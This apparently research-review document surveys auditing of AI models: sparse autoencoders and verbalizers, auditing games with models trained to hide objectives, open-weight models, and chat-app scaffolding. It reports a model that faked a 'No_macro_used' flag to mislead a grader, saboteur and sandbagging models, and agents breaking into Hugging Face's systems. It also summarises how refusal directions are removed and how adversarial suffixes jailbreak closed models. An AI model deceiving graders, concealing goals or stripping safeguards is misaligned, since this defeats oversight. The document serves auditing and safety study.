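Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and verbalizers are trained on a model's activations, so the developer of a closed model usually makes them and keeps them private. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for drawing attribution graphs, and the company has also released code and trained verbalizers for natural language autoencoders. But these releases are for models with published weights, so outsiders can learn how Anthropic examines Claude without being able to do it themselves.

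Being on a lab's premises does not necessarily help outsiders read a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how the non-profits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR's 91-page report never uses the word "activation", and its investigators could not send prompts to the main model involved. Henry thinks this was partly because the interpretability tools were immature.

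Most people learn about a closed model's internals from its system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, includes a case that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe. During training, the model received a programming task with an instruction not to use macros (shorthand commands that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway, and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. The verbalizer described this line as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the task, but the model did not mention any such trick in its reply.

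Readers can check part of this without interpretability. The script uses a macro but contains a line denying it, so that line is false if Anthropic reproduced the script accurately. Someone with enough computing power could also train a verbalizer on a published model and see how often it invents things. But the verbalizer added only the claim about intent, and readers can't check that claim without the training checkpoint, the full transcript and Anthropic's verbalizer for this model. Anthropic also chose which descriptions to print, so readers don't know how many others mentioned a grader or suggested something else.

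The claim is still somewhat credible, because a company gains little by inventing evidence that its own model cheats. That reason doesn't apply to reassuring findings. When Claude Opus 4.6 ignored the rigged tool, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph is consistent with that conclusion, but the same company produced it with another tool that outsiders don't have.

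Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a simpler test, introduced by Nitishinskaya and Schoen, of whether a model takes account of how it will be graded. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers steered its activations from "reward" towards "penalty", it gave odd numbers much more often. Any customer can type the same prompt, but the researchers warn that the original result doesn't seem to appear through the public API, because it depends on particular sampling settings. A customer who got odd numbers couldn't tell whether the finding was wrong or only the settings were different.

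## Audit experiments with and without access to internals

To measure whether access to a model's internals helps an examiner, researchers can plant something in a model and ask people or AI agents to find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can score each attempt and compare tools. They call this an auditing game and the altered model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of other species.

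### The contest over a hidden objective

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second network that scores its replies. Reward models have biases that lead them to give certain habits high scores for no good reason. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

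Other researchers later built an open replica from a Llama model, whose weights Meta publishes. They trained it on synthetic documents and demonstrations of the behaviour, and also trained it not to disclose its objective (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Introspection Adapters*). The replica ended up with dozens of habits that all served one goal.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the original model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. The teams had different kinds of access and used several techniques. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions one of them, inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder, which depends on access to internals.

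People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that replayed it many times. Each agent could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. These figures may overstate how well the agents perform, because Anthropic had also developed them on this game.

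Anthropic concluded that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning, so it is hard to attribute the success to access to the weights alone. Closed developers normally withhold their training data as well as their weights.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench is much broader. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

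The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and write the target's system prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues added one tool at a time and ran the agent 16 times on each model. At the end of each run the agent listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

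Chat alone gave a success rate of 35.5%. Three of the extra tools work because a chat model still continues text. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In text completion, it continues raw text without the chat format. The agent gained nothing from these tools when it had to write its own prompts, and often didn't use them. They were the three best tools when a helper model wrote and ran many prompts for it.

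| What the agent had besides chat | Does it use the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Five tools used activations, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. After the tougher training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. The hardest targets combined conversations with the tougher training, and no tool of either kind beat chat alone on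 them by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The results were uneven, as two cases show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the easiest version of this model, the agent found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs using chat and in 8 using a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs using activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. But it succeeded in 15 using prefilling, and in 15 using text completion with a helper model. For the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. User sampling succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

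The white-box tools performed poorly partly because the agent didn't make good use of them. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder turned up features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. A more capable auditor might get more out of the same readings. Steering towards honesty did harm for a different reason: the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

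### What counts as black-box access

Sheshadri and colleagues classify prefilling, user sampling and text completion as black-box tools because they require only text input and output. But a customer of a closed model may not be able to use them, because the developer's software normally adds the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) use the same classification in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* and acknowledge that it includes more than standard API access.

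Anyone who has downloaded a model can format its input freely. Some of the benefit that AuditBench attributes to black-box tools therefore comes, in practice, from having the weights or special permission from the developer. The fairest figure for an ordinary API customer is probably closer to the 35.5% for chat, although a customer could also use a helper model to write ordinary prompts.

Shenoy and colleagues have since reported a white-box method that does slightly better than any of these. They trained one small set of extra weights, an "introspection adapter", on nearly 600 models with known planted behaviours, all descended from the same Llama model. The adapter makes such a model describe its own behaviour. They report that the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, 53% with the next-best method and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. However, AuditBench's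 current figure for text completion is 58.0%, which reduces the adapter's lead to about one percentage point.

In the replica of the Marks model, answers also revealed 16 of the 52 habits with the adapter, compared with only 2 without it. But the answers never mentioned that the replica was trying to score well with the reward model. An auditor would still have had to work out what connected these odd habits.

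### Secrets and censored facts

Cywiński and colleagues posed a narrower problem, in which a model uses a particular fact but denies knowing it. One of their models gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but doesn't reveal what the instruction is. A third answers as though it knew whether the user is male or female, but denies having this information. A smaller language model, told what kind of secret to look for, then had to guess it.

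When the auditor asked directly, prefilling and user sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time on the instruction and the user's gender. Almost nothing worked on the secret word. White-box tools also helped with the instruction and the gender, but less. A model that has learned to refuse direct questions can refuse without using the secret, and then its activations may contain no trace of it.

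In an earlier draft, white-box tools looked much better at finding the secret word. The researchers traced this to their training data, a small, narrow set of conversations that biased the model's activations towards the secret whatever the topic. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, the unrealistic advantage disappeared.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for recovering hidden facts without planting any in a model. It used models that Chinese developers had trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. These models sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently contain some of the facts. The researchers wrote 90 questions with more than 1,500 true facts as answers and counted how many facts each method recovered.

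Ten ordinary answers to each question from one Qwen model with published weights contained 26% of the censored facts. After the researchers fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small set of examples, the figure rose to 73%. The examples encouraged honesty in general and did not cover the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model itself. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to look for censored facts and found no evidence that it helped.

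Simple black-box methods also did well. One had the model continue a raw transcript that contrasts a censored AI with an unbiased one, and another filled the prompt with 16 unrelated questions and truthful answers. Both also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Even for detecting falsehoods, the researchers came close to the best result by showing the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it and asking whether it was accurate. A linear probe on the activations took less compute. It did about as well on one Qwen model and worse on the other.

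In these experiments, people with the weights gained more from training the model further, as with the introspection adapter and the honesty fine-tuning, than from trying to interpret its internals. This fits Belrose and Pope's argument that gradients are useful even to someone who doesn't understand the network. An auditor allowed to look at activations but not to train the model would miss much of the benefit.

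### Planted and natural behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find, because fine-tuning on a single theme changes a small and readable part of the model. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They gave small models, with about a billion weights each, harmless quirks such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often.

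The quirks were still much easier to identify in some models than in others, and were often hardest to identify when the researchers had worked them into the developer's ordinary training data. Distillation, in which a new model learns from a quirky model's replies, had an even clearer effect. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% in the distilled ones. A tool's benchmark score may therefore depend as much on how the target model was built as on the tool.

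The same experiment provides some of the better evidence for white-box access. An AI investigator learned almost nothing about the quirks from reading most of these models' replies to unrelated prompts, but the activations on unrelated prompts often revealed them. This could matter a great deal to an auditor who doesn't know what would trigger a behaviour. However, the investigator had only sample replies, and Szablewski and colleagues did not try the stronger black-box tools from AuditBench.

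Unrealistic targets can also make black-box tools look better, if the models state their biases too readily. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined 163 models with planted biases in a medical setting. Black-box auditing worked better on models that stated their bias more readily, with a correlation of 0.79.

Some target models may not behave as described. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models by criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show the described behaviour in more than half of its replies to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an unmodified Qwen model did. Only 7 passed. The paper's fine-tuning method worked on all 7, but that success rate excludes the 6 models that failed the screening.

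In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected strange replies to a large set of mostly real user prompts, and an AI agent looked for the causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

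The researchers then showed another agent the original exchange and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders. None of these tools improved the predictions, even when the researchers changed the predicting model or had Claude Fable 5 optimise overnight how the agents used the tools. The tools' readings usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever described one as causing the other. Natural language autoencoder readings included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

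This is the most direct evidence against assuming that results on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. But the task was easier than an audit in one important way, because the agent already knew the behaviour and was given a suspected cause. The rules also excluded steering. The experiments that established the true causes needed only prompts and replies and cost a dollar or two per behaviour, so customers of a closed model could run similar ones.

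Most of these auditors also knew there was something to find. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often a tool raises a false alarm. The agent also succeeds if just one of its ten guesses is right, while a real auditor would have to decide which guess to report. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included benign models in a test of Anthropic's auditing methods. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The test was fairly easy, however, because the saboteurs hadn't been trained to conceal what they were doing. Models that underperform on purpose have proved hard to detect reliably, with or without access to their internals.

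The small size of the target models is another reason for caution. Llama 3.3 70B has about one fortieth as many weights as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and many of the other targets are smaller still. A frontier model might hide things better or represent them more clearly, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

### Earlier checkpoints and training data

Weights are often most informative when an auditor can compare them with an earlier version. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results by subtracting the original model's activations from those of each quirky model. They note that many frontier models have no natural counterpart to compare against. Shenoy and colleagues also needed the original Llama model to train their adapter. The adapter described planted behaviours 22–26% of the time, but this fell to 8–10% when the behaviour was already present in the starting model. An outsider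 who receives only the finished weights doesn't have the developer's checkpoints from before and after each stage of training.

Access to training data may help auditors at least as much as access to the weights. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box audits missed a model's hidden loyalty to a politician unless the auditors already knew whom it favoured, but screening the training data flagged the problem.

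AuditBench offers similar evidence. Text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had been trained on documents, but helped much less with the others. Sheshadri and colleagues think this is because raw text resembles those models' training data. If so, text completion, the best black-box tool, worked partly by getting a model to reproduce something like its training documents. An auditor with the training data could have searched those documents directly.

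## What outsiders learn from models with published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer decide who examines them. Published models therefore offer a rough test of how much secrecy keeps outsiders from understanding frontier AI. If people who have the weights can learn most of what they want to know, the developer's secrecy is the main obstacle with closed models. Otherwise, opening the closed models would help less than one might hope.

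### How far the best published models trail

Three large models became downloadable in the autumn of 2026. The French company Mistral published Large 4, which has one trillion weights, in late October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December (Amazon, 2026).

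In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The leading closed model at that point, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

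Others have measured the lag differently. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cover only hacking. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

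| Source | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
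| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Amazon's results also differ between public and private tests. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On a set of very long tasks that Amazon keeps private, K3.1 Pro scored 13.1 and Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, or the private tasks may simply be harder, and these scores can't show which. In either case, K3.1 Pro is a poor stand-in for studying how the strongest closed models behave over many hours of work.

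### What researchers found inside

Most chat models refuse to help with harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for the source of this behaviour in 13 published chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other. This gave them a direction r, which they scaled to a length of one. They then removed that direction from the running vector throughout the model:

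new h = h − (h·r) × r

Removing the direction r = (1, 0) from the vector h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), so the rest of the model can no longer use whatever the first number represented. After this change, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests, and their other abilities declined very little. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests.

Political censorship in Chinese models can also involve skipping the reasoning step. Hannah Cyberey and David Evans of the University of Virginia studied small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1 (*Steering the CensorShip*, 2025). These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, but they skipped it on some sensitive subjects. Cyberey and Evans found a direction in the activations that corresponded to skipping the reasoning. When they steered the models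 away from it, the reasoning came back and the censorship weakened. Casademunt and colleagues had shown that censored Chinese models contain facts that their answers deny, and this experiment located part of the mechanism that suppresses those facts.

Other researchers have relied on tools that a developer released with its model. In 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its small Gemma 2 models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used it in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) to find out why models invent facts. They asked Gemma about real and made-up basketball players, films, cities and songs. Some features were active when the model recognised the name, and others when it didn't. Steering with an "unknown" feature made Gemma decline to answer questions about famous people, while steering with a "known" feature made it invent details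 about people who don't exist.

That study was only partly the work of outsiders, since two of its four authors worked at Google DeepMind. The tools also came from Google, which had to store more than 20,000 terabytes of activations to train them. Few universities could have done this. Still, anyone with a good graphics card can repeat the experiment on Gemma and dispute the result, whereas outsiders can't repeat the Dallas experiment on Claude.

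### Shared machines for large models

K3.1 Pro, unlike Gemma 2, is too large to fit on one machine, so most academics who want to study a model its size need someone else's hardware. Commercial hosting companies will run a published model for them, but usually return only text.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation, was set up to fill this gap. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues describe it in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024). A researcher writes a short program on a laptop that specifies which activations to save or change, and at which layer. The software turns the program into a list of operations and sends it to a server where a copy of the model is already running. The server carries out the operations as the model runs and returns only the numbers the researcher asked for. Many people can share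 the same copy because each person's changes apply only to their own inputs.

One of the first models on the service was Llama 3.1 405B, which has about a seventh as many weights as K3.1 Pro. The service's users still depend on its operator to choose the models and allot computing time. But the operator is a research project that has no product to defend and did not make the models it hosts.

The website Neuronpedia requires even less equipment. Visitors can use a browser to look up features from Gemma Scope and other collections, read the texts that activate them and try some steering experiments.

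### What the weights leave out

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. By that standard, nearly all the leading published models are only open weights. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia has released much of their data, but not all of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

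An outsider with only the weights can ask a model about a subject, but usually can't tell whether the answer comes from one document, thousands of documents or an example that a contractor wrote. For the same reason, nobody can show from the weights alone that a developer left something out of the training data.

Published weights also don't include the rewards used in training. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro mainly through reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of areas of work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Researchers can subtract Kimi K3's weights from K3.1 Pro's to see what changed, but they can't infer the tasks and scoring rules from those 2.8 trillion differences. If a scoring rule accidentally rewarded flattery, they would have to discover the flattery first and then guess at the cause.

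Outsiders cannot check some claims about a released model without a checkpoint that the developer has not published. Moonshot says it removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. Outsiders can test the two released models, but to check the effect of the cuts, which is the drop from 90.5% to 81%, they would also need the version that Moonshot did not release.

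A model can also change between its launch and the publication of its weights. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Mistral first offered Large 4 as a preview on 6 October and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities. Mistral kept training the model during those weeks, and Stanciuc attributes its higher coding and cyber-defence scores to the extra training. Anyone who tested the preview therefore used an earlier checkpoint than the one people can now download.

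Outsiders also can't learn from the weights why a developer built a model the way it did. Cyberey and Evans found a direction that suppresses reasoning about sensitive subjects, but they couldn't find out who decided on the censorship. They also couldn't tell whether DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to skip its reasoning or whether this was a side effect of training it to avoid those subjects. Moonshot has given a reason for its cuts, but outsiders can't verify it.

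Developers also keep some control through licences. Ergo comes with a revenue-sharing licence and an acceptable use policy (Lambert 2026, *Podcast #21*). Such terms mostly concern commercial users and are much less restrictive than a contract that lets a developer influence what an evaluator publishes.

### Tracing outputs to training text

Some smaller projects publish nearly everything. They include OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), EleutherAI's Pythia, Hugging Face's SmolLM and a community project called Marin. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland has also released a national model with its weights, data and training code.

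With OLMo, people can compare what a model writes with what it read. In *OLMoTrace* (2025), Liu, Blanton and colleagues describe a tool that does this within seconds, for a model whose training data contained about 4.6 trillion tokens. It works as follows:

1. Find the longest stretches of the reply that appear word for word somewhere in the training data, using an index built in advance.
2. Keep the longest and most unusual stretches, so that common phrases don't crowd out the rest.
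3. Retrieve documents that contain them.
4. Rank the documents by how closely they match the whole conversation, and show them beside the reply.

A user who doubts a date in the reply can open the document that contains the same words and judge whether it is reliable. But a match doesn't prove that the document caused the reply. The model may have learned the fact from other pages that word it differently, which the tool would miss because it finds only exact wording. Its developers warn against treating matches as causes.

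Pythia lets researchers study how a model develops during training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models on public data in exactly the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each. This let them test whether a model is more likely to memorise a passage that appears early or late in training, and they found that the order made little difference. An outsider could not answer that question by experimenting on K3.1 Pro, because answering it requires knowing the order of the training data.

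These projects come closest to complete openness, but their models are the least like frontier models. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion weights. The largest OLMo model that OLMoTrace covered at its launch has 32 billion, about 1% as many as K3.1 Pro. No developer provides a frontier model together with its full training record.

### Whether findings carry over to closed models

Outsiders mostly study published models because they can't study closed ones, so it matters whether the results apply to both. In at least one case, they do. After Ferrando and colleagues found their "known" and "unknown" features in Gemma, Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, certain features lead Claude to say that it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress those features. When the researchers activated the "known" features for Michael Batkin, an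 invented person, Claude usually claimed that he played chess. Two companies trained these models separately, which suggests that this kind of training commonly produces the mechanism. However, Anthropic's own staff had to show that Claude has it, because outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights.

Outsiders can test some predictions about closed models through an API. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used the gradients of small published models to construct strings of apparent nonsense that made those models comply with harmful requests. They then added the strings to requests sent to closed models. When they tried several strings per request, the attack succeeded on 66% of requests to Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% of those to Claude 2. It also worked well on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, perhaps because one of the published models,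 Vicuna, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. A weakness found in one model may therefore be common in related models and nearly absent from others, and a closed developer's customers often don't know which models are related.

This test works for attacks, because an attack either produces a forbidden answer or doesn't, but it is much less useful for explanations. When a closed model refuses a request, a customer can't tell from the text whether the refusal came from a direction like the one Arditi and colleagues found or from a quite different mechanism.

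The lag between closed and published models also limits how far findings transfer. If a behaviour appears only above some level of ability, researchers outside the closed labs have to wait for a published model to reach that level, which currently takes between three months and most of a year. By then the closed developers will have released something stronger. A published model can still give outsiders a good idea of what to look for, and evaluators with access to a closed model can then ask its developer to repeat an experiment run on the published one.

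### The costs of publication

Developers and governments object to publication mainly because of misuse. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or make them keep its safeguards. Removing those safeguards can take little work. The refusal experiment needed no new training, and its change can be written permanently into the weights.

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026, has become the main example. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think published models are dangerous. Others have reported similar problems, however. The non-profit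 SaferAI gave the previous version, GLM-5.2, a set of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible harmful uses, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*

Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and a skilled attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

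Nathan Lambert, who has worked on OLMo, thinks people have exaggerated the danger. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he revisited his claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos, Anthropic's powerful hacking model, had leaked in April. By his account, GLM-5.3 was similarly capable and had been public for over a month without much visible damage. Then, in October, researchers disclosed a wave of critical software flaws. Lambert still largely stood by his view, but nervously, and he conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how people maintain software. He also noted that the Firefox attack works only if someone visits a website the attacker has set up, so finding a flaw is one step among several.

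Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use published models too, and so can governments. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, needed no agreement with Z.ai to test the weights of GLM-5.2. It judged that the model probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any published model at its release, but was well behind the best closed American models. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

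The evidence of misuse is strong enough to justify caution about publishing the most capable models, especially in hacking, where the lag is longer than for general ability. It is a weaker reason for withholding everything else, because a company could describe its scoring rules or let outside researchers run approved experiments on its servers without giving anyone a copy of the model. It is also a weaker reason for keeping an old model closed once a published model can do the same things, though the developer may still have commercial reasons, such as protecting its methods from competitors.

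## System prompts, safety classifiers and scaffolding around the model

People who download Kimi K3.1 Pro get the model without Moonshot's chat product, but most of the public uses AI only through such products. When someone types a question into a chat app, the developer's software adds text to it, may choose between several models, and can block or replace the answer. Programmers call much of this software "scaffolding". The weights contain none of it, and a developer can change it without retraining the model.

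### One question through a chat app

On 10 June 2026, the day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, this harmless question set off a safety filter, and a less capable model took over. Soon afterwards the same question got a normal answer.

A user's question passes through several pieces of software, in an order that varies between companies. In some products, a router first picks the model. OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025 that sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasons at length.

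The software then places a system prompt before the question. The prompt might include the date, descriptions of the available tools and instructions for responding if someone mentions suicide. If the app has a memory, the software adds notes from the user's earlier chats. It may also add passages retrieved from relevant documents. The model receives all this as one series of tokens, so the user's three words may be a tiny part of its input.

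Next, a separate model called a safety classifier checks the input for forbidden subjects. Depending on the result, the software may block the request or pass it to another model. Fable 5 has a biology classifier, which presumably misclassified "What is protein?" as the start of something dangerous.

If the request gets through, the model often writes a chain of thought, working text that comes before the answer. The user usually sees a summary of it or nothing. The model may also output a call to a tool, such as a web search. The scaffolding runs the search, adds the results to the input and runs the model again, which can happen hundreds of times in a long task. A classifier also checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it before it is finished.

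| Layer | What it can change | Who normally sees it | Is it in the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Which model answers | The developer, and users if the app names the model | No |
| System prompt | Tone, rules, permitted subjects | Whoever wrote it, and the public if they publish it | No |
| Memory and retrieved text | The facts the model works from | The developer, and users in part | No |
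| Safety classifiers | Whether an answer arrives, and from which model | The developer, though users may get a notice | No, they are separate models or small additions |
| Main model | The wording and content of the answer | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | Yes |
| Chain of thought | The answer that follows it | The developer, while users may get a summary | The ability to reason is, the text is not |
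| Tools | What the model can look up or do | The developer, and users in part | The skill of using them is, the tools are not |

A model learns to follow system prompts during training, so its weights determine how it would respond to any particular prompt. An inspector who has the weights can test any system prompt, but she can't work out from the weights which one the company uses.

### Published prompts and leaked ones

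Anthropic first published the system prompts for its apps in August 2024. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, compared such prompts to documentation that the companies had not provided. By then, VentureBeat reported, getting chatbots to reveal their prompts had become a hobby.

*System prompts* explains that, for current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with web search turned on, use unpublished versions. Anthropic's updates to these prompts also don't apply to the API, where customers write their own. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long document describing how its models should behave, but it has generally not published ChatGPT's prompts, which contain the instructions the model actually receives.

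Elon Musk's xAI began publishing its prompts after a scandal. On 14 May 2025 its chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. By this account, the model itself had not changed.

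Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) describes a similar case from February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an unapproved edit by an employee. Users found the edit partly because the instruction appeared in Grok's chain of thought, which xAI let them read.

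After the May incident, xAI put Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring. In the same month, Grok also questioned how many people died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the unauthorised edit had caused this. The company later said it had, but people reading the corrected prompt on GitHub could not check this.

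In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler. The public could see a line in its published prompt on GitHub telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and could see xAI remove that line. But xAI said that a software update had restored a set of old instructions for about 16 hours, and that the underlying model was not involved. A published prompt therefore has limited use unless it includes everything the software sends to the model. In August xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, an older model, but nobody could have found these edits in any model's weights.

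Where companies publish little, outsiders collect prompts that users have got chatbots to repeat. O'Reilly recommends a collection that Ásgeir Thor Johnson keeps on GitHub, because its history lets readers follow changes to the prompts. Such leaks are weak evidence because a language model can write a convincing system prompt that it never received. It may also skip lines, reword them or repeat an old prompt from its training data. If several people get exactly the same text in separate chats, the model probably didn't invent it, but the text may still be incomplete or apply only to one type of account or one experiment.

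A leaked system prompt does not show which of its lines matter. A customer can partly test this by pasting the prompt into the API, deleting one line at a time and comparing the answers. This shows how the prompt affects the model, but the test leaves out the rest of the app.

### Classifiers that check each conversation
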